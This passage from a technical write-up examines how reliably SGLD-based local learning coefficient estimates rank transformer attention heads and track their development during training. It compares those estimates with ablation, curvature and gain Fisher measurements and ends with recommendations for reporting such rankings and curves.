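The low value on natural text has several possible explanations. Heads do many other things on natural text, and Ji and colleagues identified the bracket-matching components only on synthetic strings. The natural-text results may also be noisier. In a related experiment on the first layer's heads, there were only 187 scored positions in natural text, compared with 11,882 in synthetic strings. A ranking that agrees with ablation on one kind of data may therefore not agree with it on another.

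Both correlations come from runs with nβ/γ = 10, where the estimate is practically a rescaled trace. They measure how well total curvature predicts the effect of ablation, so they are not evidence for or against the claim that SGLD estimates have the same order as the true LLCs.

What Ji and colleagues call the *gain Fisher* is a much better local measurement for someone who only wants to predict ablation effects. They scaled each component's output up and down by a fraction of a percent and measured how quickly the KL divergence rose. Over training, the gain Fisher followed the effect of full ablation with a median correlation of 0.98, after adjusting for total curvature, the model's loss, weight size and training step. Total curvature had almost no remaining relation with ablation once they accounted for the gain Fisher. Measuring the gain Fisher takes a few forward passes and no sampling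 chain.

### A stable ranking can still be wrong

The SGLD sweep of Pythia-1B gave very stable rankings, even though its chains had not converged and had left the region where the model's predictions are preserved. Dropping the burn-in from the average hardly changed the order. The order was also similar on synthetic strings and natural text, with a median correlation of about 0.90 between the two sets of estimates at ten checkpoints.

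If the SGLD chain measures how much damage a large amount of noise does, components with more weights or in more sensitive positions will rank highest with almost any data. The ranking is then a reproducible measurement of robustness to noise, but its stability doesn't show that it would match the ranking of the true LLCs.

The training curves from the sweep support the same conclusion. After adjusting for the shared influences described below, a component's SGLD curve was almost unrelated to its total curvature (−0.07) or its gain Fisher (−0.02). It was more closely related to the component's *quartic coefficient* (0.50), which measures how much faster the loss rises than its quadratic approximation. This is expected when SGLD draws are far from the trained weights, where the quadratic approximation fails.

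### Units can change the order

The units of displacement can also change a ranking. Ji and colleagues measured some heads with displacement relative to each tensor's final size and also relative to its current size. The table compares two of these heads, one in the first layer (layer 0) and one in layer 7 that reads the required bracket type. The values are half the total curvature, to which the LLC estimate is proportional at low nβ/γ.

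| Training step | Layer 0 head, final size | Layer 7 head, final size | Layer 0 head, current size | Layer 7 head, current size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 512 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 2,000 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 8,000 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| 32,000 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| 143,000 | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

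The layer 0 head ranks higher at all six checkpoints in units of final size, but the layer 7 head ranks higher at three of them in units of current size. These differences are small, but the choice of units changes the shape of the layer 7 head's curve considerably. Its curvature halves and then recovers in one set of units, and rises at every checkpoint in the other. Someone looking for the moment when this head forms would reach a different conclusion depending on the units.

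Small changes in other settings can also move features of a curve. In earlier work on the full two-layer transformer, the estimates fell from about step 6,500 to 8,500. Wang and colleagues noticed that this period came slightly earlier on several data sets, from about step 5,500 to 8,000. They think the most likely cause is that they had raised nβ from 23 to 30. If so, one can't date an event to within a thousand steps from a curve measured at a single setting.

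### Curves that rise and fall together

Many quantities change gradually during training, so almost any two curves will be correlated. If both rise throughout, their rank correlation is 1 even if they have nothing else in common.

Ji and colleagues compared the SGLD curves with the development of a particular feature. They trained a *probe*, a linear model that reads a quantity from the network's internal vectors, to predict the distance back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The network learns to represent this distance during training: on strings with two bracket types, the share of variance that the probe explained rose from 3% to 68%. At the checkpoints for which they had stored complete SGLD traces, they found these median correlations between a component's curve and the probe's:

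- 0.71 for the curves themselves
- 0.59 after removing a linear trend over the order of the checkpoints
- 0.05 for the changes from one checkpoint to the next

The 0.71 is the median over components, most of which have no known role in matching brackets. A relationship that holds for the typical component can't show which components compute the distance.

The correlation of 0.05 doesn't prove that there is no relation, because noise matters more when taking differences. Suppose two curves measure the same quantity, whose real changes between checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.01, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected correlation between the measured changes is only 0.11. Repeating the measurements or comparing checkpoints further apart would reduce this problem.

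If noise in the SGLD sweep brings every checkpoint of the full model close to uniform guessing, as it did the final one, the curve of estimates is just the ordinary loss curve turned upside down. It will then seem to track any ability that improves as the loss falls, which would explain the shared trend.

Ji and colleagues used stricter controls for their curvature measurements. Across checkpoints, the median correlation between a component's total curvature and its ablation effect was 0.59. It fell to 0.15 after they used regression to remove the variation in both curves predicted by the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. With the same adjustment, the correlation between changes in the two curves between adjacent checkpoints was 0.51.

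Even that 0.51 is mostly not specific to the component. To test this, they paired each component's curve with the median ablation curve of the whole population, then with the curve of another component chosen at random.

| Change in the component's | With its own ablation effect | With the population's median effect | With a random other component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
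| Quadratic estimate at nβ/γ = 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The last two rows are also adjusted for total curvature. Total curvature follows the model-wide trend almost as well as it follows the component's own ablation effect. This matters for SGLD estimates because, at most published settings for single heads, they are close to a rescaled trace.

The estimate at a very high nβ/γ, which behaves more like a count of directions, is more specific, but its correlation with a component's own ablation effect was only 0.09 for the 26 components that Ji and colleagues had placed in the bracket-matching circuit, compared with 0.47 for the others. They suggest that a circuit component grows by having a larger effect along directions that the loss already constrains, which would raise the trace but not the count. Even a perfect count of constrained directions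 could therefore miss the growth of the components that matter most for the task.

A rise in a head's curve is weak evidence that the head itself has learned something, because changes elsewhere in the network can also affect the curve. Ji and colleagues divided each change in a component's curvature between three sources, using hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier layers for 35%, and the rest of the network, mainly later layers, for 44%. Late in training, when curvature rose, the changes in the component's own weights would typically have lowered it.

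Sudden events are easier to test than gradual trends. Cullen and colleagues report that LLC curves for whole networks track the onset of generalization in grokking. But other quantities also change when a network starts to generalize, so testing these curves requires the same controls.

One useful control is a training run in which the event never happens. A forum post from 2026 describes such a test in a toy network that compresses sparse features into two dimensions. The LLC estimate drifted about three times as much in a setting where the network kept only two features, which need no compression, as in a setting where it usually packs in more. Of 20 random seeds in the second setting, only about a quarter showed the clean jump that the LLC was supposed to detect. These estimates were for whole networks, so they don't directly test estimates for single heads, but they do show that a change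 in the LLC isn't enough to conclude that a circuit has formed.

### Adding up eight heads

Ji and colleagues' joint estimate for the first layer's eight heads was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates. At the settings of their Metropolis-corrected chains, the sum predicted from the heads' total curvatures is about 4.1, so the same percentage gap would put the joint estimate at about 3.9.

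The small gap does not show that the heads are nearly independent. At a low nβ/γ, the separate estimates almost add up to the joint estimate even for components that overlap completely, because the trace of a matrix is the sum of the traces of its diagonal blocks. For example, take the loss ½μ(u + v)², where each weight can fully compensate for the other, and let x = μnβ/γ. The separate estimates add up to x/(1 + x), and the joint estimate is x/(1 + 2x). The joint estimate is 5.8% lower than the sum at x = 0.066 and 50% lower at x = 100.

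Removing all eight heads together does far more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each one, which shows that they back each other up. Over training, changes in the sum of the heads' curvatures correlated with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing them together (0.03). Adding up single-head estimates can therefore badly underestimate the importance of a group of heads that perform the same function. The joint LLC estimate is even lower, so measuring the group's importance requires ablating all its heads together.

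### What to report with a ranking or a curve

A reader can judge a comparison between components or checkpoints only if the authors report how they made it and how easily it changes. The following rules cover the problems above:

- Use the same nβ, γ, units, loss, data and scored positions for everything in the comparison. Step size and run length can differ if each estimate has stopped depending on them. If heads and MLPs need different settings, rank them separately.
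- Repeat the ranking at several values of nβ/γ, in another choice of units and on fresh data of the same kind. Give the rank correlations and name the components that move a long way. If the claim is about more than one kind of text, repeat the ranking on each.
- Train or find models from other random seeds before making claims about how a type of head develops. More chains on the same checkpoint are not a substitute.
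- Compare the estimates with simpler measurements, at least total curvature and the size of the weights. If these give the same ranking, say so.
- When using ablation as a comparison, state what replaced the output, and include joint ablations for components that might back each other up.
- For training curves, plot the model's loss next to the estimate. Report correlations for levels and for changes, adjusted for loss, weight size and training step, along with the result of pairing each curve with another component's.
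- Don't treat neighbouring checkpoints as independent. Ji and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling blocks of 16 checkpoints, which leaves only about nine separate blocks in the whole run.
- Choose the settings on checkpoints that don't enter the final statistics. Ji and colleagues set aside six checkpoints for this and used the other 148 for their results on curvature and ablation.
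- Publish the sampler and its step-size convention, every setting, the mask, the number of chains and draws, and whether the average includes the burn-in. Also list the settings that were tried and rejected.
- Report every negative, divergent or unconverged run, with its component and checkpoint, and state the rule for excluding runs. If failures are concentrated in one type of component or one stage of training, leave those places blank in the ranking or curve instead of filling them in.
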